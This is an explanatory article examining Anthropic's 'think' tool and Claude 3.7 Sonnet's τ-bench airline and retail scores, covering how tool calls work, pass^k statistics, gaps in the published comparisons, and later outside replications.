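# Anthropic's "think" tool and Claude's scores on τ-bench

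## What the "think" tool is and how τ-bench scores an agent

The "think" tool lets a language model write down a thought in the middle of a task and does nothing else. In March 2025, Anthropic reported in *The "think" tool* how its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model did on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test. The model's success rate was 37.0% with neither the tool nor a prompt written for those tasks, and 57.0% with both, a relative gain of 54%.

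It is odd that a tool with no function should matter at all. The explanation starts with how models use tools in general.

### How a call to the tool works

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema (the fields that a call has to fill in). To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, such as a reservation lookup with the reservation number in the right field. A program outside the model runs the lookup and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own". The cycle repeats until the model replies to the user instead of writing another request. A model working in this kind of loop is called an agent.

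The "think" tool is called like any other tool, but it only records what the model writes. Anthropic's sample definition, which comes from τ-bench, consists of the name "think", a short description and one required text field, "thought". According to the description, a call will not obtain new information or change the database, but will "just append the thought to the log".

Suppose a customer asks to cancel a flight. The agent calls "think" and fills in the field. One of the sample thoughts in Anthropic's post starts with what the agent still has to verify: the user ID, the reservation ID and the reason for cancelling. It then lists the rules to check: whether the customer booked within the last 24 hours, what the ticket class and insurance are if not, and whether any part of the trip has already taken place. It ends with a plan. The outside program has nothing to run, but the loop needs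 a result before the model can continue, so the program returns an empty result or a bare acknowledgement. Willison's (2025) blog note on the post, also titled *The "think" tool*, describes the tool as a "no-op", the programmer's word for an instruction that has no effect.

What remains is the text. A model produces each new word from everything in its context, meaning the whole conversation so far, its own earlier output included. So a thought that the agent writes at step five is part of the input at step six. No new fact has arrived, but the context may already hold a long policy and a reservation record, and the right action may depend on combining a rule from one with a date from the other. Without the tool, the model has to make that combination implicitly, while it is already writing the request to cancel or to rebook. With the tool, it can first write the intermediate conclusion in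 a sentence, and the next step then has that sentence to go on. (A wrong conclusion stays in the context too, of course, and can mislead every later step.)

None of this was new in 2025. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, described a method of alternating written reasoning with actions, and their formal statement of it fits the "think" tool almost exactly. At step $t$ an agent has a context $c_t$, made up of its past observations and actions, and picks its next action from a set $A$. ReAct enlarges the set to $\hat{A} = A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. An action $\hat{a}_t$ from $L$ is a thought. It leaves the outside world as it was and brings no observation back, and its whole effect is on the context:

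$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

They tried this on Google's PaLM-540B, with a few worked examples in the prompt. Adding thoughts modestly improved the agent's scores on the two tasks that required looking things up in Wikipedia, from 25.7% to 27.4% on multi-step questions and from 58.9% to 60.9% on verifying claims. They also found a failure specific to the method, in which the model repeats its previous thoughts and actions and cannot get out of the loop.

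The source of ReAct's gains is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the gains on tasks such as a text-based household game to how closely the prompt's worked examples resembled the problem at hand, not to the interleaving of reasoning with action. This objection also matters for the "think" tool, because Anthropic's 57.0% came from a prompt with worked examples of thoughts about airline tasks.

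In practice, ReAct and the "think" tool differ in how the model records its thoughts. ReAct has the model write thoughts and actions in a special format. The "think" tool makes the thought an ordinary tool call, so, as Willison points out, it relies on the model's existing training in when to call a tool.

### Extended thinking as it worked in March 2025

Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length before it answered. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), published with the model in February, introduced a mode that users could turn on or off, with a budget that let developers cap the amount of reasoning. This raises the question of why the model would also need a tool for thinking.

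The "think" tool differs from extended thinking mostly in when the model can reason. Anthropic's *Extended Thinking with Tool Use*, a notebook of code examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, shows the model reasoning before its first tool request and then not again until the user's next message. In one recorded run, the user asks for the weather in London and the latest technology news. The model reasons, requests the weather, then requests the news and writes its answer without reasoning again after either result. That hardly matters for two unrelated lookups, but it could matter a good deal in customer service, because the fact that settles a case is often in a record the agent looks up, and the customer's message may not hint at it. An agent with the "think" tool can stop and reason after reading that record.

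The "think" tool and extended thinking also differed in what the model kept. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking* documentation from mid-2025, the system removed earlier reasoning from the context when the user sent a new message. Thoughts written with the "think" tool stayed because they were ordinary tool calls. In a conversation with several customer messages, an agent with the tool could therefore still use its early notes, while an agent with extended thinking alone had only its past tool calls, their results and its replies.

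Anthropic described the "think" tool's reasoning as less comprehensive than extended thinking, and recommended extended thinking for mathematics, simple tool use, and coding without tools. The two also no longer differ in timing. In the updated version of the same notebook, *Extended thinking with tool use* (Albert, 2025), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reasons between tool calls with no special setting.

### What an agent has to do in τ-bench

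Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) built *τ-bench* at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, and first released it in 2024. The name is short for tool-agent-user interaction. The benchmark has two domains, an airline with 50 tasks and an online shop with 115.

In each task the agent talks to a customer played by a second language model (GPT-4 in the original setup). That model follows a script, hidden from the agent, that sets out who the customer is and what they want. It doesn't see the agent's tool calls. The agent has a policy document in its prompt and a set of tools that read from or write to a database. The airline database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the agent can reach it only through 13 tools, 6 of which can change the data. The agent can take at most 30 actions per conversation, counting both replies and tool calls, so under the original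 rules a call to "think" would use up one of the 30.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues illustrate the airline domain with a customer who wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. The agent looks up the reservation and finds that the customer booked a basic economy ticket at 18:00 on 14 May. The policy forbids changes to basic economy tickets but allows customers to cancel them within 24 hours of booking. It is now 15:00 on 15 May, 21 hours after the booking, so the agent has to refuse the change and offer to cancel the ticket and book a new flight. The customer asks it just to cancel, and it does. The "think" tool is for situations like this, where the agent has everything it needs in its context after a single lookup but has to connect a cabin class, a timestamp and two rules before it writes anything.

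Scoring ignores how the conversation went and looks at where it ended. A trial counts as a success if it meets two conditions:

- The final database is identical to the one correct outcome that the task's writers fixed in advance.
- The agent's replies contain any text that the task requires. In one retail task, for example, the agent has to tell the customer two amounts, and the scoring code searches the replies for "54.04" and "41.64".

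The score is 1 if both hold and 0 otherwise. In the basic economy example, an agent that turned the customer away would leave the reservation in place and score 0. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the general point with a flight-booking agent, whose outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database, not whether the agent says it booked the flight.

This makes scoring fast, and no human has to judge individual conversations, but it has two drawbacks. First, an agent can break the policy and still pass. Yao, Shinn and colleagues give the example of an agent that issues a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which the rules require. The database ends up the same either way. Second, the scores depend on the answer key being correct, and Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a university leaderboard's page for the benchmark,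 lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

### Why the airline rules are harder

A sensible person might guess most of the retail rules. A customer can return or exchange a delivered order once, and cannot exchange an item for a different type of product. The airline rules are more arbitrary, and they interact. The number of bags a passenger may check for free depends on both the customer's membership tier and the cabin. In Anthropic's example, three economy passengers check two bags each. A regular member gets one free bag per passenger and pays $150 in total for the other three, while a silver member gets all six free. Separate rules limit how a customer may combine travel certificates, credit cards and gift cards in one payment.

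The software does not catch every mistake. The retail and airline tools return an error if the agent tries to charge a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. But when the agent books a flight, it has to work out the number of paid bags from the policy and enter it correctly itself.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues tested how much the rules matter by removing the policy document from the agent's prompt and running the tasks again. On retail, GPT-4o (OpenAI's leading model at the time) fell from 61.2% to 56.8%. On airline it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. In other words, GPT-4o could do most of the retail tasks it was ever going to do on common sense and the tools alone, while about two thirds of its airline successes went away with the rules. The older GPT-3.5 barely moved on airline, from 10.8% to 9.6%, and the likely reason is that it had not been able to apply the rules in the first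 place. (GPT-4o's airline score in the paper's main results is 35.2%, so a difference of two points, which is one task in 50, should not carry much weight. A fall of 22 points is another matter.)

The ablation is good evidence that airline success depends on working through the policy. Yao, Shinn and colleagues varied only the policy, so the ablation does not show that writing thoughts down helps with this. But it is a reason to expect a "think" tool to help more on airline than on retail, and so is their analysis of 36 GPT-4o failures on retail. A quarter were wrong decisions that came from misreading the domain or its rules. More than half were wrong details, such as an incorrect argument in a tool call or a wrong total price.

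### Scoring repeated trials

The simulated customer words things differently each time, so the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. For a company that handles thousands of similar requests, an agent that gets a refund right four times out of five is not much use. Yao, Shinn and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent trials of a task, averaged over tasks. If an agent runs each task $n$ times and succeeds in $c$ of them, the estimate is

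$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of groups of $k$ trials that contain only successes. Suppose a task has 4 successes in 5 trials. For $k = 1$, the fraction is 4/5, so pass^1 is 0.8, the ordinary success rate. For $k = 2$, there are 10 ways to pick a pair from the 5 trials, and 6 of them contain only successes, so pass^2 is 6/10. Squaring 0.8 would give 0.64, but squaring a success rate estimated from a few trials gives a result that is slightly too high on average. For $k = 5$, pass^5 is 0, because the only group of five includes the failure.

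An older and more common measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ trials succeeds:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

For the same task, pass@2 is 1, because only one trial failed and every pair therefore includes a success. The two measures are equal at $k = 1$, but as $k$ grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. Pass@k is useful to programmers who can test ten candidate solutions and keep the one that works, but a customer gets only one conversation and can't choose the best of several.

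Because pass^k is an average over tasks, it also gives some information about how an agent's successes are spread across them. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 0.5 at every $k$, while one with an even chance on every task scores 0.5 at $k = 1$, 0.25 at $k = 2$ and about 0.03 at $k = 5$. Real agents fall somewhere between. On retail, GPT-4o dropped from just over 60% at $k = 1$ to just under 25% at $k = 8$, whereas an agent with a 61% chance on every task would have dropped to 2%.

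## Anthropic's experiment: design, scores and missing comparisons

Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the airline tasks in four configurations: a baseline with neither the "think" tool nor extended thinking, extended thinking alone, the tool alone, and the tool with an optimized prompt that gave extra instructions for the airline domain. On the retail tasks, Anthropic reported only the first three.

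### The optimized prompt

The prompt instructs Claude to call the tool before taking any action, and before replying to the customer after receiving tool results. In each thought, Claude should list the rules that apply, confirm that it has all the information it needs, compare the planned action with the policy, and check the tool results for errors.

The cancellation checklist and the baggage calculation, both described earlier, follow as worked examples. The baggage example, which is about a new booking, also lists the payment rules. A customer can use at most one travel certificate, one credit card and three gift cards. These must already be in the customer's profile, and the customer loses any unused balance on the certificate. The example ends with a five-step plan, from getting the user ID to getting explicit confirmation.

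Besides explaining when to think, the prompt repeats some of the airline's rules in compact form, next to an example of how to apply them. A model might benefit from that without ever calling the tool. Anthropic also doesn't say how it developed the prompt. If it did so by studying Claude's failures on these same 50 tasks, some of the gain might not carry over to new airline requests.

### The scores

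These are Anthropic's airline scores, where the column for each k gives pass^k, the chance of succeeding in all of k trials:

| Airline configuration | k=1 | k=2 | k=3 | k=4 | k=5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Think" tool + optimized prompt | 0.584 | 0.444 | 0.384 | 0.356 | 0.340 |
| "Think" tool alone | 0.404 | 0.254 | 0.186 | 0.140 | 0.100 |
| Extended thinking alone | 0.412 | 0.290 | 0.232 | 0.192 | 0.160 |
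| Baseline | 0.332 | 0.206 | 0.148 | 0.116 | 0.100 |

The retail scores are higher and much closer together:

| Retail configuration | k=1 | k=2 | k=3 | k=4 | k=5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Think" tool alone | 0.812 | 0.735 | 0.685 | 0.650 | 0.626 |
| Extended thinking alone | 0.770 | 0.681 | 0.623 | 0.581 | 0.548 |
| Baseline | 0.783 | 0.695 | 0.643 | 0.607 | 0.583 |

On retail, the tool raised the ordinary success rate from 0.783 to 0.812, while extended thinking came out slightly below the baseline.

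The airline scores in Anthropic's post differ between the text and the table. In the text, the tool with the prompt scores 0.570 and the baseline scores 0.370, which gives the 54% relative gain. In the table, the scores are 0.584 and 0.332, a relative gain of 76%. Anthropic does not explain the difference.

The airline scores in the table appear to come from 250 trials, with Claude attempting each of the 50 tasks five times. On that assumption, 0.584 and 0.332 are exactly 146 and 83 successes, and the other airline entries also work out to whole numbers. The figures in the text would require 142.5 and 92.5 successes, so they can't be exact results from 250 trials. They could come from a different set of runs (57 and 37 successes in 100 trials would fit), or someone may have rounded them to two decimals and added a zero. This is all inference, since Anthropic does not state the number of trials.

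The scores from the model's launch in February 2025 also agree with the table. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, a news item on the launch, lists 58.4% on airline and 81.2% on retail. The table is the better basis for comparison because the text has no figures for the other two airline configurations.

### How much of the gain came from the tool

In the table, adding the tool alone raised the airline score by 7.2 percentage points, and adding the prompt to the tool raised it by another 18.0, for a total gain of 25.2.

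Anthropic tested three of the four combinations of tool and prompt, leaving out the prompt without the tool. It could easily have tested this by keeping the checklist and worked examples and removing the references to "think". Without that score, the improvement can't be divided into 7.2 points for the tool and 18.0 for the prompt. The published scores are compatible with the prompt alone scoring 0.55, which would mean the tool added almost nothing to a good prompt, or 0.35, which would mean the prompt was nearly useless without somewhere to write the thoughts down.

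The comparison with extended thinking has a similar gap. Anthropic describes the tool with the prompt as significantly better than extended thinking, but reports no score for extended thinking with the same airline instructions. Without those instructions, the tool scored 0.404 and extended thinking 0.412, a difference of two successes in 250 trials. Two months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* described combining extended thinking with added instructions, but for the newer models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic reported no τ-bench scores for those models without extended thinking, so the results do not supply the missing comparison.

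The scores for larger k show something else about the tool. If the inference about five trials is right, they reveal how many tasks Claude solved five times out of five, how many it solved four times, and so on. Take the baseline. Its pass^5 of 0.100 means that it solved 5 of the 50 tasks every time. Its pass^4 of 0.116 means that 29 of the 250 possible groups of four trials contained only successes. Each perfect task accounts for five such groups, which makes 25, and a task with four successes accounts for one, so there must have been 4 of those. Repeating the subtraction for smaller k gives the rest:

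| Airline tasks, by successes in five trials | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Think" tool + optimized prompt | 6 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 17 |
| "Think" tool alone | 13 | 11 | 8 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Extended thinking alone | 16 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Baseline | 20 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 5 |

(The subtraction could easily have produced fractions or negative numbers if the guess about five trials were wrong.)

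On the airline tasks, the tool alone reduced the number Claude failed in every trial from 20 to 13, but the number it solved in every trial stayed at 5. With the prompt as well, that number rose to 17. Anthropic wrote that the improvements from "think" held up to k=5, and took this as a sign that the tool helped with edge cases and unusual scenarios. The improvements did hold for the tool with the prompt, and for the tool alone on retail, where pass^5 was 0.626 against 0.583 for the baseline. But on airline, the tool alone and the baseline both scored 0.100 at k=5. Five tasks is a small number, and a lucky trial or two would change it, but these results are not evidence that the tool by itself made Claude reliable on airline tasks.

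### Which differences exceed sampling error

Anthropic gives no error bars for its τ-bench scores. Four months earlier, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), by an Anthropic researcher, recommended reporting a standard error with every score and gave the formulas for calculating it. The counts above allow a rough estimate of the standard errors.

The calculation treats the tasks as a random sample from all the requests that an airline customer might make. Let $s_i$ be the share of the five trials that Claude passed on task $i$, and $n$ the number of tasks. The standard error of the average score is then

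$$SE = \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(s)/n}$$

Here $n$ is 50, not 250. Miller points out that repeated attempts at one question are not independent, so pooling them would give the wrong standard error. The formula gives a standard error of about 5 points for each of the four airline configurations. The standard error of a difference between two configurations is $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$, or about 7 points, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference.

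There is a narrower question, whether Claude does better on these particular tasks. Then the choice of tasks is no longer a source of error, and only luck from one trial to the next matters. With five trials, the variance of a task's score from that luck is roughly $s_i(1-s_i)/4$, and the intervals shrink by more than half. The table gives both versions, in percentage points:

| Comparison | Difference | 95% margin, new tasks | 95% margin, same tasks |
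|---|---|---|---|
| Airline: tool + prompt vs baseline | +25.2 | ±14.1 | ±6.4 |
| Airline: tool + prompt vs tool alone | +18.0 | ±14.0 | ±6.7 |
| Airline: tool + prompt vs extended thinking | +17.2 | ±14.7 | ±6.3 |
| Airline: tool alone vs baseline | +7.2 | ±13.8 | ±6.5 |
| Retail: tool alone vs baseline | +2.9 | ±8.0 | ±3.3 |
| Retail: tool alone vs extended thinking | +4.2 | ±8.1 | ±3.3 |

The margin for new tasks is probably too wide, because the same tasks tend to be hard in every configuration. Miller recommends comparing scores task by task for this reason, but Anthropic's post does not include results for individual tasks. The true margin should lie somewhere between the two columns.

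All three differences involving the optimized prompt exceed both margins. In the airline domain, the tool alone gained 7.2 points over the baseline, which is well inside the wider margin and barely outside the narrower one, so the gain is suggestive at best. The retail gain over the baseline falls within both margins. The text and the table differ by 1.4 points for the tool with the prompt and by 3.8 for the baseline, about what one would expect from running the same configurations twice.

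### The "planning tool" and the step limit

Anthropic's launch announcement of 24 February 2025, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, came out a month before the post and included an appendix on how the company obtained its τ-bench scores. According to the appendix, which Notebookcheck reproduces in *Anthropic launches smarter Claude 3.7 Sonnet AI that can play Pokémon Red*, Anthropic added instructions to the airline policy telling Claude to make better use of a "planning" tool, in which it would write down its thoughts as it worked. The launch scores are the same as those in the March tables, so this was almost certainly the "think" tool under an earlier name, and the scores quite possibly came from the same runs.

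According to the appendix, Anthropic also raised the limit on steps (model outputs) per conversation from 30 to 100, because thinking uses up steps. The March post doesn't mention this change. Most conversations finished in under 30 steps, and only one went above 50.

Anthropic does not state the baseline's step limit. If it was still 30, the configurations differed in one more respect. The lower limit is unlikely to explain much of the 25-point gain, because an agent that writes no thoughts needs fewer steps. The higher limit may have mattered more for the runs with the "think" tool. Anthropic says only that "most" conversations finished within 30 steps, so dozens could have run longer. Under the original limit, those would have stopped early and probably scored 0.

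The baseline looks low. On the leaderboard in their code repository, Yao, Shinn and colleagues list the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.460 on airline, well above the 0.332 that Anthropic reports for its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two scores are not strictly comparable, since Anthropic mentions small improvements to the dataset in between. Princeton HAL's leaderboard page *TAU-bench Airline* lists four runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with different scaffolds and amounts of reasoning allowed, that scored 44%, 44%, 52% and 56%. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) regraded HAL's stored runs and found 0.49 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with ordinary tool calling, on the 41 tasks whose correct solution involves looking up or changing data.

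One possible reason is that Anthropic's baseline lacked the "think" tool, which Anthropic notes is part of τ-bench's standard environment and which outside runs may well have included. But even Anthropic's score with the tool alone, 0.404, is below all four of HAL's. Each HAL score comes from a single run with a standard error of about 7 points, and the setups differ in other ways too, so the lower scores don't prove that Anthropic's baseline is wrong. The choice of baseline does change the relative gain, however. Improving from the HAL average of 49% to 58.4% would be a relative gain of 19%, not 54% or 76%.

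### The coding result and Anthropic's advice

Anthropic also added the tool to its setup for SWE-bench, in which a model fixes real bugs in software projects. It used a different description of the tool there, suggesting that Claude brainstorm several fixes after finding the source of a bug and assess which would be simplest and most effective. Anthropic compared 30 samples with the tool to 144 without it and found an average improvement of 1.6% (t = 6.71, p < .001, effect size d = 1.47).

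An effect size ($d$) above 0.8 is conventionally considered large. A gain of only 1.6% can exceed that because $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the samples. If the 1.6% means percentage points, the standard deviation was about 1.1 points. That is far too small for individual bugs, where each result is either 0 or 100, so each sample was most likely a run through the whole benchmark. Scores for whole runs vary little because the successes and failures average out. If the same gain were divided by the standard deviation across individual bugs, $d$ would be about 0.03.

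The large $d$ means that the improvement was easy to detect, but it was small, about 8 more bugs fixed out of 500. This experiment is still better evidence about the tool than anything in the τ-bench tables, because Anthropic set out to isolate the tool's effect and ran enough samples to measure it. But the tool came with advice on how to debug, and the experiment does not separate the advice's effect from the tool's.

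Anthropic says in a footnote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved with the same configuration, and concludes that the benefit extends to other Claude models. It gives no scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Based on these results, Anthropic recommends the tool for agents that have to process the output of other tools before acting, follow detailed policies, or take a series of steps in which mistakes have serious consequences. It found no improvement when a task needs only one tool call or several at once, or when there are few rules to follow, and it warns that using the tool lengthens prompts and output. It also advises developers to write examples for their own domain and to put long instructions in the system prompt, which is set at the start of the conversation, instead of in the tool's description. The airline scores support the advice about examples much more strongly than the advice to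 add the tool, because only the configuration with examples was clearly better than the baseline. Anthropic published no figures on where to put the instructions or on the cases in which the tool did not help.

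## Tests on other models and tasks, and Anthropic's later advice

Yao, Shinn and colleagues, who built τ-bench, were the first to try a "think" tool on it. In June 2024, nine months before Anthropic's post, they added a "think" function to their tool-calling agents and found that it did not help. They reported the result in one sentence, without scores, and suggested that developers had not trained most tool-calling models to reason this way.

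That could be part of the reason Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better, since Anthropic introduced extended thinking with that model. But Anthropic says Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no such mode, improved too. Models from 2024 could also already make some use of written thoughts. When Yao, Shinn and colleagues had agents write their actions as plain text instead of using built-in tool calls, adding a thought before each action consistently raised the leading models' scores. They believed this was because the text format was unfamiliar to the models, and writing a thought helped them get from what they had observed to what they should do.

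The two results may not conflict, however. Yao, Shinn and colleagues describe adding only the function, so their test is comparable to Anthropic's configuration with the tool alone. That configuration gained 7.2 points in the airline domain, about the size of the sampling error, and a test in 2024 could easily have missed a gain that small. Anthropic's large gain came with the optimized prompt, so the 2024 result is not evidence against it.

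### Making agents think before every step

*Thinking Makes LLM Agents Introverted* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of a "think" tool on τ-bench. The researchers, most of them at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, used enforced thinking, in which an added instruction told the agent to call "think" before every other action, including every reply to the customer. They compared these agents with ordinary tool-calling agents on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks and on 224 phone-assistant tasks from another benchmark, ToolSandbox.

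The first version of the paper, from February 2026, covered seven models. It also tested thinking in plain text, as in ReAct. The table gives pass^1 in per cent, without thinking and then with it:

| Model | Airline, "think" tool | Retail, "think" tool | Airline, plain text | Retail, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.0 → 42.0 | 75.2 → 73.2 | 50.0 → 52.0 | 72.2 → 73.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.0 → 52.0 | 69.0 → 68.1 | 46.9 → 51.0 | 67.0 → 67.8 |
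| GPT-4o | 44.0 → 42.0 | 64.0 → 57.9 | 44.9 → 40.0 | 66.7 → 66.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.0 → 20.0 | 67.8 → 37.4 | 60.0 → 60.0 | 64.4 → 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 54.2 → 58.0 | 73.0 → 66.4 | 52.0 → 56.0 | 73.2 → 69.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 34.0 → 18.0 | 60.0 → 53.9 | 14.0 → 30.0 | 16.5 → 10.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | – | – | 34.0 → 40.0 | 54.4 → 22.6 |

(For Gemini on retail and gpt-oss-120b on airline, the paper states falls of 37 and 14 points, which do not match its own scores.)

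With the tool, scores fell for every model on retail and for all but DeepSeek-V3.1 on airline. In plain text, five of the seven models improved on airline and only GPT-4o got worse, although Li and colleagues write that the trend is similar to the one with the tool. On retail, four of the seven got worse. The plain-text results are roughly what one would expect if written reasoning helps with complicated rules and does little for simple ones.

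Gemini is the clearest case. Its airline score fell 38 points when it had to call the tool but didn't fall when it wrote its thoughts as text, so thinking itself can't have caused the drop. The compulsory tool call is a more likely cause.

Li and colleagues later revised the paper, reducing the list to five models and running every task three times. Scores again fell for four of the five models in each domain, but the exceptions were different. On airline, GPT-4.1 rose from 44.0 to 52.0, whereas in the first version it had fallen from 58.0 to 52.0. On retail, gpt-oss-120b rose from 63.8 to 66.7, having lost six points in the first version.

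GPT-4.1's score without thinking therefore moved by 14 points between two versions of one paper, which is more than most of the effects in the table. The first version's airline scores look like single runs through 50 tasks, and a single run has a standard error of about 7 points. The fall in four of five scores isn't strong evidence either. If compulsory thinking made no difference and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, at least four of five would fall about 19% of the time. The revised results are a good reason to doubt that compulsory thinking helps these models, since none of the five improved in both domains, but a weaker reason to think that it does harm.

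### Did the agents tell customers too little?

Li and colleagues think enforced thinking makes agents "introverted". The agent reasons in private, writes shorter replies and leaves out information the customer needs. The customer then makes a bad decision, and the agent carries it out.

In the main example, a retail customer wants to return several items and cancel a garden hose from a recent order. The order contains other items, and the shop's policy does not allow an agent to cancel just one. According to the hidden script, the customer will drop the cancellation if it can't apply to the hose alone. The agent without the "think" tool explained that it could only cancel the entire order, and the customer kept the order. The agent with enforced thinking listed the hose under a heading for a pending order to cancel and asked for confirmation. The customer said yes, and the task failed.

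A similar case occurred in the airline domain. A customer with a one-stop outbound flight asked for nonstop flights, forgetting that the return flight was already nonstop. The thinking agent offered nonstop options in both directions, and the customer changed the return flight unnecessarily. The other agent first read out the existing reservation.

To measure the effect more widely, Li and colleagues counted replies of at least 150 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). DeepSeek-V3.1's average fell from 1.24 to 0.40 such replies per conversation. They also had GPT-4.1 split the agents' replies into single statements and count those that gave the customer information. The count fell for nearly every model. A human expert who checked 20 DeepSeek conversations also found a drop, but a smaller one, from 47.1 to 37.8 statements per conversation, where GPT-4.1 had counted 47.8 and 32.5.

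Most of the agents said less, but it is less certain that this is why they failed, because the models whose replies changed most are not the ones whose scores fell most. Gemini's count of long replies barely changed (0.42 to 0.34, not significant), but its scores fell sharply. GPT-5's count hardly changed either, and it lost 8 points in the airline domain. DeepSeek had one of the sharpest drops in long replies, but its airline score rose.

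The example conversations also suggest a somewhat different explanation. If the agents were keeping useful conclusions to themselves, the missing fact should appear in their private thoughts, but it doesn't in either case. In the garden-hose case, as Li and colleagues note, the agent overlooks the restriction on cancelling single items. In the airline case, the agent's thought includes the nonstop flights on offer but not the fact that the customer already has one.

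In another example from the revised paper, a customer wants to return two items and exchange a third from the same order, but the policy allows only one or the other. Li and colleagues rewrote the reply from a failed conversation in three ways: adding the missing rule, adding what was in the agent's thought, or just making the reply longer. The version with the thought added includes the order number and the fact that the new boots are in stock, but not the rule, because the agent had not thought of it.

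In these conversations, the agent went wrong by planning its next step without checking the policy. Li and colleagues may have encouraged this, since they instructed the agent to think about its next step but didn't mention rules. When they classified a sample of thoughts, more than half of those from the GPT models were plans for further actions. In its optimized prompt, Anthropic instead told Claude to list the applicable rules and compare its plan with them.

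A better instruction did help GPT-4o with enforced thinking. Li and colleagues added a short section to the policy telling the agent to be active with the customer and disclose as much information as possible. The airline score rose from 35.3% to 48.0%, or from 53 successes to 72 over three trials of 50 tasks. Luck between trials could explain a gain of about 11 points at most (at the 95% level), so the 12.7-point gain is probably real for these 50 tasks. In the first version of the paper, the same section had added only 2 points on airline for GPT-4o without the "think" tool, and nothing for Gemini.

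This supports the idea that poor communication caused some of GPT-4o's failures. It also resembles Anthropic's result, in which the largest measured gain, 18.0 points, came from giving instructions to an agent that already had the tool.

### Why this does not replicate Anthropic's test

Li and colleagues did not test any Claude model. Several of the models they tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, already reason before they respond, so for those models the comparison was between the model's own reasoning and the same reasoning plus compulsory notes. Anthropic's baseline, by contrast, had extended thinking turned off.

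Li and colleagues' agents also had no choice about when to think, whereas Claude could ignore the tool in Anthropic's configuration with the tool alone. Their setup was closer to the one with the optimized prompt, which told Claude to think before acting. But that prompt also included worked examples, and Li and colleagues gave their agents none.

The limit on steps could also matter. Li and colleagues do not state one in the paper or its appendix. τ-bench originally allowed 30 actions, so an agent that has to think before every action could take only 15 others. The paper's statistics work out to an average of 16 turns per task on retail and 12 on airline. If a turn means one action by the agent, an average retail task with enforced thinking would take 32 steps, which is over the original limit. Anthropic raised its limit to 100 to make room for the thinking steps. If Li and colleagues kept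 the original limit, some of the failures they attribute to poor communication may be conversations that ended too early.

The study is therefore evidence against a rule that agents should always stop and think. It does not settle whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained from a tool it could use when it chose, with good examples of how to use it.

### Removing the tool from a puzzle solver

Moghe and Chin (2026) report a cleaner test in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, though on a very different task. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles, with no customer or policy involved. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

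Moghe and Chin used DeepSeek V3.2 with its built-in reasoning turned off. For each puzzle, five agents looked for patterns and wrote notes on what they found. Five more agents read these notes, and each wrote a program to carry out the transformation. The system ran the programs on the example grids, ranked them by how many grids they got right, and submitted the best two different answers. Under this pass@2 scoring, a puzzle counted as solved if either answer was correct.

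In the full system, all the agents had a "think" tool. Moghe and Chin removed it from the agents that wrote the programs and changed nothing else. On 400 puzzles, pass@2 fell from 57.50% (230 puzzles) to 51.75% (207 puzzles), with a 95% interval for the loss of 2.5 to 9.0 percentage points. The cost per puzzle fell by 32%, from $0.25 to $0.17.

Even without the tool, these agents had a place to write their reasoning, because the form they used to submit a program had a field for it alongside the code. The tool therefore added something beyond a single chance to explain themselves.

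Moghe and Chin point out that their test does not separate two possible causes. The agents with the tool wrote more text, and more reasoning may lead to better answers however the agent records it. Or a private place for notes, apart from the fields that hold the answer, may help. The agents without the tool cost less, which fits the first explanation but does not rule out the second. A test could separate the two explanations by giving agents without the tool the same amount of room to reason elsewhere.

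The loss may also be slightly overstated. Moghe and Chin chose the full system's settings after comparing 45 combinations on the same 400 puzzles, so its score probably includes some good luck, an advantage the version without the tool did not have.

Still, a "think" tool helped a model here that was not otherwise reasoning, and neither was Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's baseline. The only published test that isolates the tool's effect on Claude appears to be Anthropic's own coding experiment, which found a gain of 1.6%. Nobody outside the company seems to have run Claude on the airline tasks with and without the tool while keeping everything else the same.

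### Reasoning between tool calls

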